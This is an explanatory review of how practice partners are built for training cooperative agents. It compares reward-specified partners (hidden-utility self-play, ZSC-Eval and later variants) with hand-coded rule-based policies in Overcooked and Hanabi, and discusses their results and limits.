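# Reward specification versus hand-coded policies for training agents to coordinate with partners

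## Why artificial partners are needed and the two ways to make one

Cooperative AI studies agents that work with others towards a shared goal. An agent's partner is often unfamiliar, either a person or another developer's program. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when an agent works well with an unfamiliar partner without further training. An agent normally has to practise with a partner before it can do this, so somebody has to decide how the practice partner behaves.

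A designer can create a reward-specified partner by writing a reward, a number that scores what happens in the game, and letting the partner learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Or the designer can write the partner's decision rules directly as a program, called a hand-coded policy. A policy is any rule, learned or written, that maps what an agent observes to what it does.

Training takes more games than people can play, so agents need artificial practice partners. The standard training method, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. At each timestep the agent observes the game, its policy picks an action, and the game returns a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained their final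 agents for 100 million timesteps each, or 250,000 games of 400 timesteps. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, collected about 18,000 timesteps of people playing with people for each kitchen in their cooking game. They used these records to train a model that imitates people, then used the model as a practice partner. The model is a workable substitute, but they had to gather new games for every kitchen.

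### Why an agent trained with itself fails with others

The easiest partner to make is a copy of the agent. In self-play, a policy trains by playing with copies of itself or with a second policy that learns alongside it. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not carry over to cooperation. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who plays worse than those the agent trained against can only raise the agent's score. When both players share one score, a partner's unexpected move can lower it.

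For example, in a small meeting game, two agents move about an open field with four landmarks spaced evenly on a circle. They earn a reward of 2 if both go to the same landmark, whichever it is, and nothing otherwise. A pair that trains together will happen to meet at one landmark, earn the reward, and return there more and more often. The pair now has a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if both agents follow it.

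Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, trained 20 self-play policies on this game, in five runs of four, and had each play 20 episodes with itself. Thirteen each always met at a single landmark, and the other seven each used one landmark in 65 to 85 percent of episodes. In the third run, one policy always went west and another always went north. Each earns the full reward with its own copy, but the two together earn nothing unless one of them changes course. In the fifth run, all four policies used the west landmark most often, so they would do well when paired with one another but could still fail with a partner that goes east.

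Both agents can see the whole field, so an agent could watch where its partner is heading and follow. In self-play, it has little reason to learn this, because its partner is a copy of itself that already goes to the right place.

More reward during training does not help either, and can hurt. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, since that is the best score a pair can get. But two strangers who each settled on a 1-point lever match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Had both chosen the 0.9 lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time. In the landmark game, no option stands out like this, so an agent does better to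 watch its partner and adjust.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Hu and colleagues found that a strong self-play method scored 23.97 out of 25 when its agents played with the partners they had trained with. When they paired agents from separate training runs of the same method, the average fell to 2.52. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner treated it as "play your second card". The problem also occurs with language models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a code-writing agent whose hint convention was internally consistent but arbitrary, so it failed to coordinate with other agents.

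### The cooking game

Much of the research on partners uses one test environment, which Carroll and colleagues based on the video game Overcooked. Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At each timestep a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. To make and serve a soup, the chefs must fetch three onions, put them in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, scoop the soup into it, and carry it to the serving counter. Both chefs then receive the same reward of 20, whoever did the work. In most kitchens either chef can do any of these subtasks, and the score depends heavily on how they divide them.

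Self-play agents form conventions here too. In a kitchen with two pots, Carroll and colleagues saw them use only the top pot. Such an agent would stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its human partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents moved in one fixed direction for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Making a soup takes a long sequence of correct moves, which an untrained policy will rarely complete by chance. Carroll and colleagues therefore used a shaping reward, an extra reward during training that speeds learning or steers behaviour. They gave the agents small rewards for putting an onion in a pot, picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and scooping the soup, and reduced these rewards to zero as training went on.

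Yu and colleagues added tomatoes to the game. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but the tomatoes are further away. A mixed soup earns nothing. Other versions differ in smaller ways, such as whether a full pot starts cooking by itself or a chef has to switch it on. Some researchers report points and others report deliveries, so scores can't be compared directly across papers.

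### Training against a pool of partners

The usual remedy for a private convention is population play. The designer first builds a pool of partners that behave differently from one another, then trains a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from the pool.

The aim of the second stage rests on the idea of a best response. Write J(a, b) for the total reward that policies a and b earn together on average. The best response to a partner b is the policy a that makes J(a, b) as large as possible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperators, use this as their yardstick: they divide the cooperator's score with a partner by the score of that partner's best response. With a pool of K partners, the cooperator trains to maximise the average

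(1/K) × [J(a, b₁) + J(a, b₂) + … + J(a, b_K)].

In the landmark game, suppose the pool holds four partners, each of which always goes to a different landmark. A cooperator that always goes west earns 2 with one of them and 0 with the rest, an average of 0.5. A cooperator that watches and follows earns 2 with all four, so training favours following. If all four partners go west instead, as in the fifth run above, always going west earns the full reward with everyone, and training no longer favours watching the partner. Teiletche and colleagues saw this effect when they trained cooperators against their self-play pools. The cooperators earned the full 2.00 with a test partner that goes to whichever landmark is closest to its teammate, but averaged 0.80 with one that always heads for the farthest landmark.

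Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple way to fill the pool of partners that later work treats as a baseline. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that the agents might settle on different conventions. They also saved each agent when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained, so that the pool covered different levels of skill. Then they froze the partners so that the cooperator had to adapt to them. When they left out the earlier versions, the cooperator's deliveries with a model of human play fell from 10.6 per episode to 4.7.

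This recipe can still miss human preferences, because every partner in the pool learned from the same game reward. In Distant Tomato, Yu and colleagues found that every policy in such a pool cooked only onion soup, the efficient choice. A person may prefer tomatoes, but when a human partner started a tomato soup, the cooperator put onions in the pot and ruined it. With a test partner that only placed tomatoes, the cooperator averaged 15.6 points per game, less than the value of one soup.

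A varied pool does not solve everything. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) found that several self-play and population methods trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones. But the tomato problem has a fairly clear remedy, which is for someone to put a chef who prefers tomatoes in the pool.

### Three roles that a designer can fill by code or by learning

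An experiment in population play involves three kinds of agent: the training partners in the pool, the test partners that the cooperator meets only after training, and the cooperator itself. Each can be a hand-coded program or a trained policy, so it is easy to lose track of which is which. The main experiments fill the roles as follows.

| Experiment | Training partners | Test partners | Cooperator |
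|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Learned from the game reward | Learned and untrained agents, a model of human play, people | Learned |
| Yu and colleagues | Learned, half of them from altered rewards | Hand-coded programs, models of human play, people | Learned |
| Wang and colleagues | Depends on the method under test | Learned from altered rewards, people | Learned |
| Teiletche and colleagues | Programs written by a language model | Hand-coded programs | Learned |

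The cooperator is a learned policy in all four, but it doesn't have to be. Hu and colleagues mention a Hanabi program that Eger, Martens and Córdoba wrote by hand in 2017 to play well with people. It averaged around 15 points with human partners.

Yu and colleagues used hand-coded chefs only to test their cooperator, not to train it, so its scores with those chefs are not evidence of how well hand-coded partners work for training. Wang and colleagues warn that if the same method generates both the training partners and the test partners, the two groups will resemble each other and the test will be unreliable.

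### One chef, written both ways

Take the chef who prefers tomatoes. To specify this chef by a reward, the designer starts from event features. An event feature is a signal that equals 1 when a named event has just occurred and 0 otherwise. The designer gives each event a weight:

| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Game reward (20 points for a served soup) | 1 |
| This chef puts a tomato in a pot | +10 |
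| This chef puts an onion in a pot | −10 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The result is a behaviour-preferring reward, which is the task reward plus weighted bonuses or penalties for chosen events. The weights above are among the values that Yu and colleagues tried in Distant Tomato. Under the task reward alone, either kind of soup is worth 20 and onions take less walking. Under the new reward, a chef that fills a pot with three tomatoes earns 3 × 10 + 20 = 50 once the soup is served, while one that uses three onions earns −30 + 20 = −10. The chef still gains 20 when an onion soup cooked by its teammate is served, so it has a reason to help serve it.

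The designer then trains this chef together with a teammate that receives only the ordinary game reward. The two policies improve against each other until, ideally, each is a best response to the other, and the designer then adds the chef to the pool.

Here, shaping partner behaviour means that a designer sets the reward the partner trains on, not that one agent rewards or pressures another during play. Unlike the rewards that Carroll and colleagues phased out, the tomato bonus stays in force to the end of training, because the designer wants the partner to have that preference.

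To write the same chef by hand, the designer skips the reward and states what to do. One of the test partners that Yu and colleagues coded follows roughly these rules:

```
at each timestep:
    if every pot is full:
        walk to a random empty tile
    else if holding a tomato:
        go to a pot with room and put the tomato in
    else:
        go to the tomato dispenser and take a tomato
```

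The programmer also has to supply a routine for "go to" that finds a path through the kitchen and around the other chef. But the rules need no training, and anyone can read them to see what the chef will do.

The two chefs differ slightly. The scripted chef never touches an onion or serves a soup, because its script contains no instruction to do either. For the reward-specified chef, training determines both behaviors. It may learn to fetch dishes or leave them to its teammate, and it could in principle place an onion if the gain elsewhere outweighed the 10-point penalty.

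A language model can do the writing in either case. If it writes the program from a plain-language description of the behaviour, the result is a model-written policy. The designer still has to check the finished partner by watching it play, whether a person or a model did the writing. Teiletche and colleagues measure adherence, the share of trial episodes in which the partner shows the intended behaviour. A tomato chef that behaves as described in 8 of 10 episodes has an adherence of 0.8.

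## The case for describing partners by a reward

The reward for the tomato chef needed only two event weights. A designer who changes the weights and trains again gets a different chef, perhaps one that fetches dishes but leaves the serving to others. The main attraction of the reward-based method is that the designer only has to list some events and what each is worth, rather than write a policy that gives an action for every situation that can arise in the kitchen. The training algorithm finds the actions, including ones the designer never thought about, such as which way to walk round a teammate.

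Yu and colleagues cite research in economics and cognitive science showing that people's aims often differ from the goal someone has set them. They argue that people's preferences in a game usually concern events, such as handling an ingredient or delivering a soup. Wang and colleagues rely on the broader reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the total of some reward. If so, a designer who knows what kinds of partner an agent will meet can write each kind as a reward, which they say takes much less effort than coding its behaviour by hand.

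### How hidden-utility self-play makes partners

In 2023, Yu and colleagues turned this idea into a method called hidden-utility self-play (HSP). It treats the tomato chef's training as one case of a two-player game. One player, with policy a, tries to maximise the task reward, and the other, with policy b, tries to maximise a reward hidden from its teammate.

Write J(a, b | R) for the average total of reward R when a and b play together. A solution to the game is a pair of policies (a\*, b\*) from which neither player can gain by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium:

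J(a\*, b\* | R_task) ≥ J(a, b\* | R_task) for every policy a

J(a\*, b\* | R_hidden) ≥ J(a\*, b | R_hidden) for every policy b

The designer wants b\* for the training pool.

To get one, the designer first lists m events and writes the hidden reward as a weighted sum of their event features, φ₁ to φ_m:

R_hidden = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

A fixed bound limits the size of each weight. Yu and colleagues treat the task reward as one more term in this sum, so its weight can be zero.

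The researchers drew each partner's reward weights at random from a short list of values for each term, rather than picking them by hand. In their three onion-only kitchens, the reward has six terms with two or three possible values each, which allows 216 rewards. Distant Tomato has eleven terms and allows 34,992. For each kitchen, they drew 36 rewards and trained a partner on each for 10 million timesteps.

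Many of these partners turn out alike, because the same behaviour can be optimal under several rewards. Yu and colleagues therefore filter them. They count how often each event happens in an average game with each partner, and write n_k(i) for the count of event k with partner i. The diversity of a set of partners is the sum, over all pairs i and j and all events k, of

|n_k(i) − n_k(j)| / (largest count of event k for any partner).

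The procedure starts with a random partner and keeps adding whichever partner raises this sum the most. Suppose one chef places 30 tomatoes per game and a second places 27, and neither takes any dishes, while a third places no tomatoes and takes 10 dishes. The first two differ by 3/30 = 0.1, while the first and third differ by 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from the first chef, the procedure would add the third before the second.

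Yu and colleagues kept 18 of the 36 partners in this way. They added 18 more that had learned from the task reward alone. These were six policies, each saved at three stages of training, from an earlier method called maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which adds a bonus for variety in the actions of the whole pool.

The cooperator then trains with partners drawn at random from the 36. Its network has a memory, so it can use a partner's earlier moves to work out what the partner prefers. The variety of partners makes this stage unstable unless the algorithm learns from many games at once. Yu and colleagues ran 300 games in parallel, after finding that training with 50 or 100 became erratic and broke down in three of their five kitchens.

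### What the theorem guarantees

Yu and colleagues also prove that hidden rewards can, in principle, account for any fixed behaviour: for any policy b, there is a hidden reward R_hidden for which the game has an equilibrium (a\*, b\*) with b\* = b (Lemma 5.1).

A policy here gives the probability of each action based only on the current state of the game. The partner can react to where its teammate is standing, but it cannot change its habits in response to earlier moves. The lemma therefore covers only non-adaptive partners, which excludes a person who walks clockwise, notices that the agent keeps getting in the way, and switches direction for the rest of the game.

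In their proof, Yu and colleagues work backwards from the partner's behaviour to a reward. They fix the partner's policy b and let a\* be a best response to it under the task reward. With a\* fixed, the teammate is part of the partner's environment, and they need a reward that makes b optimal in that environment. They give each player a small bonus, scaled by a number α, for varying its actions. The optimal policy then takes action x in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, x)/α), where Q(s, x) is the total reward the player expects after taking x. Since b gives these probabilities, they can solve for Q and then for the reward. The same reward may have other equilibria, so training on it may not produce b.

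Theorem 5.1 extends the lemma from one partner to a population. Let P_H be the distribution of people the agent will meet. For any margin ε > 0, there is a distribution of hidden rewards, with an equilibrium partner for each, such that any cooperator A that does best on average with those partners satisfies

E[J(A, b)] ≥ max_a E[J(a, b)] − ε, where b comes from P_H and J counts the task reward.

In other words, practice with the right mixture of hidden-reward partners is almost as good as practice with the people themselves.

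To prove this, Yu and colleagues round each person's action probabilities to multiples of 1/K, which leaves a finite number of policies. They find a separate reward for each policy and give it the same share as the people whose behaviour rounds to that policy. The loss from rounding stays within ε if

K ≥ 4|A|R_max / (ε(1 − γ)²),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward in one timestep, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each timestep of delay. With six actions, a soup worth 20 points and the γ of 0.99 from their experiments, keeping the loss within the value of one soup takes K = 240,000.

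That is far from 18 partners per kitchen. The theorem also requires a mixture of rewards that matches the human population, which nobody has measured. It allows rewards to be any function of state and action, while HSP uses only weighted sums of events. The theorem supports the general idea of describing people by rewards, but experiments are needed to test whether a small random sample of event rewards is good enough.

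### Results with scripted partners

Yu and colleagues tested their cooperators with hand-coded partners that had strong preferences. They compared HSP with three methods whose pools learn only from the task reward: Strouse and colleagues' method, MEP, and trajectory diversity, which trains the policies in a pool to follow different courses of play. All four methods used pools of 36 policies. The table shows the average points per game.

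| Kitchen | What the scripted partner does | Best of the three other methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 334.8 | 376.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots, delivers soup | 298.5 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 124.0 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves dishes on counters | 107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 |
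| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots, delivers soup | 180.4 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots, delivers soup | 329.1 | 324.5 |

HSP leads by more than 5 points in seven of the ten pairings, and the other three are close to ties. In Distant Tomato, with the partner that only places tomatoes, HSP scored 277.9, about fourteen soups per game, while the three other methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3, about one soup per game.

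The scripted partners in Distant Tomato behaved differently from those in the pool. By event counts, they differed from their nearest neighbour by 1.90 on average, compared with 0.70 for the trained partners. But Yu and colleagues had given a weight to placing a tomato, so the pool could already include chefs that liked tomatoes. The test therefore shows that a cooperator can carry over what it learned from trained tomato chefs to a scripted one, but not how it would handle a preference for an event that had no weight. The partners that leave things on counters are a closer test of that, since the onion-only kitchens had no weight for doing so. The gains there were smaller, and with one of these partners HSP had no advantage.

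In Distant Tomato, the cooperator also earned 10 extra points during training for fetching a tomato when an unfilled pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one. Yu and colleagues reduced this shaping reward only by half over training, whereas they phased shaping out completely in other kitchens. They appear to have used the same bonus for every method, so it can't explain the gap by itself. But a cooperator that trains with onion cooks will rarely see a pot with tomatoes in it, so it will rarely earn the bonus.

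This fits a later finding by Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025). In *OvercookedV2*, they expanded an agent's training to include the situations it might face with an unknown partner. They found that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from situations the agent has never seen, and concluded that the game is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. If they are right, the tomato chefs in the pool may help mainly by showing the cooperator pots with tomatoes in them. That would still be useful, but learning to handle such pots is simpler than inferring what a partner wants.

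In the three onion-only kitchens, Yu and colleagues also paired the agents with models that imitate human players. HSP beat the best other method by 9 to 13 points in Asymmetric Advantages, depending on which side the agent played, and roughly tied with it in the other two kitchens. The researchers attribute the small difference to the models, which reproduce only a narrow part of how people play.

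### Which partners belong in the pool

Yu and colleagues tested two of their choices about the pool, using the same human models as test partners. The full method, with 18 filtered preference partners and 18 task-reward partners, averaged 160.3 points in Coordination Ring and 107.0 in Counter Circuit across the two starting positions. When they skipped the filtering and kept all 36 preference partners alongside the 18 task-reward partners, the averages fell to 138.9 and 84.4. When they trained with only the 36 unfiltered preference partners, the averages were 157.6 and 97.2. Neither change made much difference in Asymmetric Advantages.

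They conclude that duplicates harm the cooperator and that a pool should include some partners who simply play for the score. The results from Counter Circuit give some support to the second conclusion, but the first is less secure. Both altered pools contained the same number of unfiltered preference partners, duplicates included, yet the smaller pool did better in both kitchens, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation for the drop. The cooperator may have had too little practice with each of the larger pool's 54 members, although doubling the pool from 36 to 72 made little difference to most results for the other three methods.

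### From training partners to test partners

Wang and colleagues used the same idea for testing. If rewards can describe the partners an agent is likely to meet, they can also be used to create a standard set of unfamiliar partners for comparing agents. But test partners have to be reasonable, and drawing weights at random doesn't ensure that. In HSP, half of all draws give the task reward a weight of zero. In Distant Tomato, a draw can also include 10 points for a "catastrophic placement", which means adding an ingredient that makes a promising pot worthless. A partner with both weights would earn points for ruining soups and none from the task reward.

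ZSC-Eval keeps the task reward in every partner's reward to stop partners from sabotaging the game. No event weight may exceed 20 in absolute value, and at most three may be nonzero. The table compares the weights for onion kitchens.

| Term | HSP | ZSC-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
| Takes a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 | −20, 0, 10 |
| Picks up a cooked soup | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 5, 10 |
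| Puts an ingredient in a pot | −10, 0, 10 | −20, 0, 3, 10 |
| Delivers a soup | −10, 0 | −20, 0 |
| Stands still | no weight | −0.1, 0, 0.1 |
| Task reward | 0, 1 | 0.1, 1 |

The event weights in the right-hand column would allow 864 combinations. The limit of three cuts these to 274 and rules out partners with many unrelated quirks. The task reward can still be small. At a weight of 0.1, a served soup is worth only 2 points, so a partner that loses 20 points for delivering will leave that job to its teammate. But it gains a little whenever the teammate delivers, so it has no reason to get in the way. Wang and colleagues also discarded any partner that could not complete a single delivery with its best response.

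Up to 194 candidate partners were trained for each kitchen, and the test partners had to be chosen from among them. To test a cooperator's range, the chosen partners should require different responses from it. Selecting the partners that behave most differently from one another doesn't ensure this, because two partners can behave differently and still require the same response. For example, a chef that never touches dishes and one that never delivers may both need a teammate who does the serving.

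So Wang and colleagues compare the best responses instead. For each candidate i, they record a list θ_i of how often each event occurs in its best response's play. For any set of candidates, they build a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product θ_i · θ_j, and use its determinant as the set's best-response diversity. For two best responses, the determinant is 1 if their counts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 if both have counts (1, 0). The researchers sample many sets, favoring those with larger determinants, and keep the best one. They also add less skilled versions of the chosen partners, saved earlier in training. The determinant is always zero for a set with more partners than there are events to count, so the designer's list of events limits how many partners this measure can tell apart.

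Wang and colleagues also use the best responses for scoring. Even an ideal teammate may score only 60 points with a partner that refuses to deliver, so a raw score of 50 is excellent with that partner but poor with an efficient one. They therefore divide an agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner, a ratio they call best-response proximity.

They drop the top and bottom quarters of these ratios and average the rest. This keeps a few odd partners from dominating the result, but it also means that a cooperator could fail completely with nearly a quarter of its partners without any effect on its main score. That is presumably why they advise reporting the spread as well.

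Wang and colleagues compared seven training methods in nine kitchens, using three pool sizes for most of the methods. HSP came first in 13 of the 27 comparisons and MEP in 8, while plain self-play came last in 22. The ranking was close to the one they obtained with human players. However, HSP had an advantage in these comparisons because its training partners were constructed in nearly the same way as the test partners. Wang and colleagues describe the two constructions as analogous, apart from the tighter reward and the different selection rule. In a football game with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, HSP scored 0.80, and three other methods scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

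Every method did worse with the more skilled half of the test partners, and larger training pools helped less with those partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that current methods don't produce enough skilled partners with different styles. They also acknowledge that a designer has to know the game well to choose the events and can hardly list them all. Yu and colleagues note the same limitation.

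Researchers still use this recipe. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, applied it to a burrito-making game in which each agent sees only a 7 × 7 window around itself. They trained 24 candidates per kitchen and selected 12 as test partners. Their method, which estimates where an unseen partner is and what it will do next, scored 249.0 in an open kitchen, against 165.5 for the next best. In a kitchen that forces the agents to cooperate, all seven methods scored between 17.6 and 25.4, so testing with these partners barely distinguished the methods there.

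### Learning from the best responses

Training a partner on a reward also produces a teammate that can work well with it, called its best response. HSP discards this teammate once the partner is trained. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), which comes from a different team than ZSC-Eval, uses it as a teacher. The team recorded games between each of 36 partners from an HSP pool and that partner's best response. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to read up to five past games and predict what the best response would do next. During testing, the network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts only by reading its most recent games with the current partner.

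Across five kitchens, with new partners chosen by best-response diversity, CooT averaged a proximity of 0.57 and HSP averaged 0.44. Both learned from the same kind of pool, so the gain comes mostly from how CooT learns. But HSP did as well or slightly better in Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages. The biggest gap was in Bothway Coordination, where CooT scored 0.96 and HSP 0.53. A simple network that copied the best responses without reading past games scored 0.94 in that kitchen. CooT also gets 50 games in a row with each partner and improves over roughly the first 15, so this is an easier test than working well with a stranger straight away.

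In one experiment, Wang, Chuang and colleagues show how a single weight can define a partner's style. One chef loses reward for staying on the same tile, another gains reward for it, and a third gets a large penalty for taking dishes. They let CooT adapt to one chef and then swapped in another without warning. CooT recovered its usual score with the new chef after one to six games, 3.7 on average.

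### Choosing the weights instead of drawing them

HSP draws its weights at random and sorts the partners afterwards. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, asked whether choosing the weights more carefully helps. Unlike HSP's partners, theirs share a goal and differ only in their shaping rewards. For example, two companies' self-driving cars may both aim to reach a destination, but one company's training may have put more weight on speed and the other's on safety. In Overcooked, the shared goal is to deliver soups, and there are six shaping rewards, each with a weight from 0 to 10. Three are for events, such as picking up a dish, and three are for being close to a pot, a soup or the dish dispenser.

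Powell and colleagues compared four ways to choose ten sets of weights:

- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, proposed ten sets after reading the game's code and the results of 41 earlier training runs.
- A small neural network learned from the same 41 results to predict a score from the weights, then picked the best of 1,000 random sets.
- A stratified grid divided each weight's range into ten equal strips and took one value from each strip.
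- The last method drew every weight at random.

For each set of weights, they trained a pool of partners and a best response to that pool. The ten best responses acted as one cooperator by voting on every move. The baseline was also a vote among ten best responses, but all ten were trained with the same standard weights. The test partners were trained with random weights unknown to the cooperator. The table gives the average task reward in three kitchens.

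| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Prediction network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Standard weights, ten voting | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Standard weights, one policy | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| HSP, one policy | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

Varied weights beat the voting baseline in every kitchen, even when they were chosen at random. The grid and the prediction network improved on the baseline by 62 to 119 percent. Variety alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the prediction network covered only 63 percent of the available range, the least of the four, and still came first in two kitchens. It favoured weights that had trained strong players before, so using it requires 41 earlier runs.

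HSP's low scores here are weak evidence about its choice of weights, because it entered as a single policy against groups of ten, and voting by itself more than tripled the baseline's score in Random3. HSP did about as well as the single baseline policy. Powell and colleagues also criticise HSP for drawing weights at random without enforcing diversity, but this criticism overlooks its filtering step. Still, their results suggest that a designer should spread the weights evenly or learn from past runs before training any partners, instead of training 36 and discarding half.

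A designer can even do without a list of events. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the task reward and subtracts a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to a chosen state, such as a chef standing in a certain corridor. The partner must find another way to do the job, and each blocked state leads to a different habit. A single network takes the blocked states as an input and learns to play all these partners, so the designer doesn't need to train each one separately.

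In Coordination Ring, Kang and colleagues' cooperators averaged 316 points when paired with cooperators from other training runs of the same method, compared with 175 for the best of six earlier methods. HSP was not among the six, so the comparison doesn't show whether blocked states work better than event weights. The researchers did find that the choice of state matters. Blocking a state that the task depends on, like the spot where a chef picks up plates, produces a partner that can barely cook. When they picked states at random instead of avoiding essential ones, the average score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. Too large a penalty also lowered the score.

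## The case for writing the partner's policy by hand

The main argument for writing partners by hand is that a hand-coded partner, like the scripted tomato chef, never does anything its program leaves out, whatever the kitchen and whoever the teammate. A penalty in a reward only discourages an action. Because people can read the rules, a researcher can also predict a move before the game starts, put the partner in a chosen situation to check what it does, or change one line to get a partner that differs in one respect. A programmer can include conventions that people already use but that training may never reach. Hand-coding also avoids the problem of making practice partners and test partners by the same method.

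A hand-coded policy guarantees only what the partner tries to do. For example, a chef coded to place only tomatoes will place none if its teammate keeps every pot full of onions.

### How a rule-based Hanabi agent picks a move

Hanabi shows how such programs work. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card in the stacks. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank, and uses one of eight tokens. Discarding a card restores a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives.

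*Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (2018) defines a rule-based agent as one that checks a list of rules in order of priority and makes the move given by the first rule that applies. In *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) published the full rule lists for several agents, including Piers, which has nine rules.

Suppose Piers is playing with one partner. The red and blue stacks each hold a 1, and the other three are empty. The team has three lives and five hint tokens. Piers knows that one of its cards is a 2 but not which colour, and its other cards are less likely to be playable. It can't see any other 2s. Its partner holds a green 1 and knows only that the card is green.

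| Order | Rule | Result on this turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the deck is empty and more than one life remains, play the card most likely to fit | The deck still has cards |
| 2 | Play a card that is certain to fit | Piers has no such card |
| 3 | If more than one life remains, play the likeliest card if its chance is at least 60 percent | The 2 has a 40 percent chance |
| 4 | Tell the next player with a useful card its missing colour or rank | Piers points out its partner's 1s |
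| 5 | With fewer than four tokens, point out a card that a teammate can safely discard | Not reached |
| 6 | Discard a card that cannot fit | Not reached |
| 7 | Discard the oldest card | Not reached |
| 8 | Give a random hint | Not reached |
| 9 | Discard a random card | Not reached |

The figure is 40 percent because only four of the ten 2s in the deck, two red and two blue, would fit. If the green stack also held a 1, six of the ten would fit, and Piers would play the card under rule 3. With one life left, it would skip that rule and look for a hint to give.

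IGGI, a more cautious agent from the same team, plays a card only when that card is certain to fit, so a reader can conclude that its rules will never lose a life. Watching a trained network can't establish this, because the network could play a thousand games without a mistake and still make one in the next.

Rules can also capture human conventions. Walton-Rivers and colleagues give the example of a player who holds a red 1 and a blue 1 when only the red stack has a card on it. A hint about 1s would point to both cards, but the red 1 can no longer be played. People point out the blue card instead, and the player infers that it is the one to play. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, built this convention into an agent called Cyclone, which can favour hints that single out a playable card. By contrast, no human player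 would guess that the learned agent's colour hint meant "discard your first card".

### How rule-based agents score with learned ones

In 2017, Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested eleven agents, none of them trained by reinforcement learning. The agents played in teams of two to five with seven kinds of teammate, including one that moves at random. Piers had the highest average score, 11.18 points, just ahead of IGGI with 10.96.

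Canaan, Togelius and colleagues made that comparison in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020). They rewrote the seven teammates for newer software and paired them with five agents trained through self-play using Rainbow, a standard reinforcement learning method. Two of the seven teammates, the random agent and a deliberately bad one called Flawed, scored close to zero with every partner. The table averages the two-player results for the other five teammates.

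| Agents | With a copy of itself | With others of its kind | With the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rule-based agents | 14.6 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Five Rainbow agents | 18.6 | 18.8 | 5.9 |

The rule-based agents score as well with an unfamiliar partner of their own kind as with a familiar one. So do the Rainbow agents, unlike the learned agents that Hu and colleagues tested. But when rule-based agents played with Rainbow agents, even the best pairing averaged only 8.94 points.

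Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, found the same pattern with six rule-based agents and eleven new Rainbow agents. They call a pairing a success if its score falls between the scores each agent gets with a copy of itself. They counted all 15 rule-based pairings as successes, although one scored 15.88, which was 0.05 points below that range. The best pairing of a Rainbow agent with a rule-based one averaged 7.29.

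Jeon and Kim point out that the rule-based agents resemble one another because they share rules. So their good scores together don't show that hand-coding makes an agent easy to work with. A programmer can also write a private convention into an agent. Canaan and colleagues describe agents whose hints follow an agreed code that all the players can read at once. These agents average more than 24 points with four or five players, but they depend on every player knowing the code.

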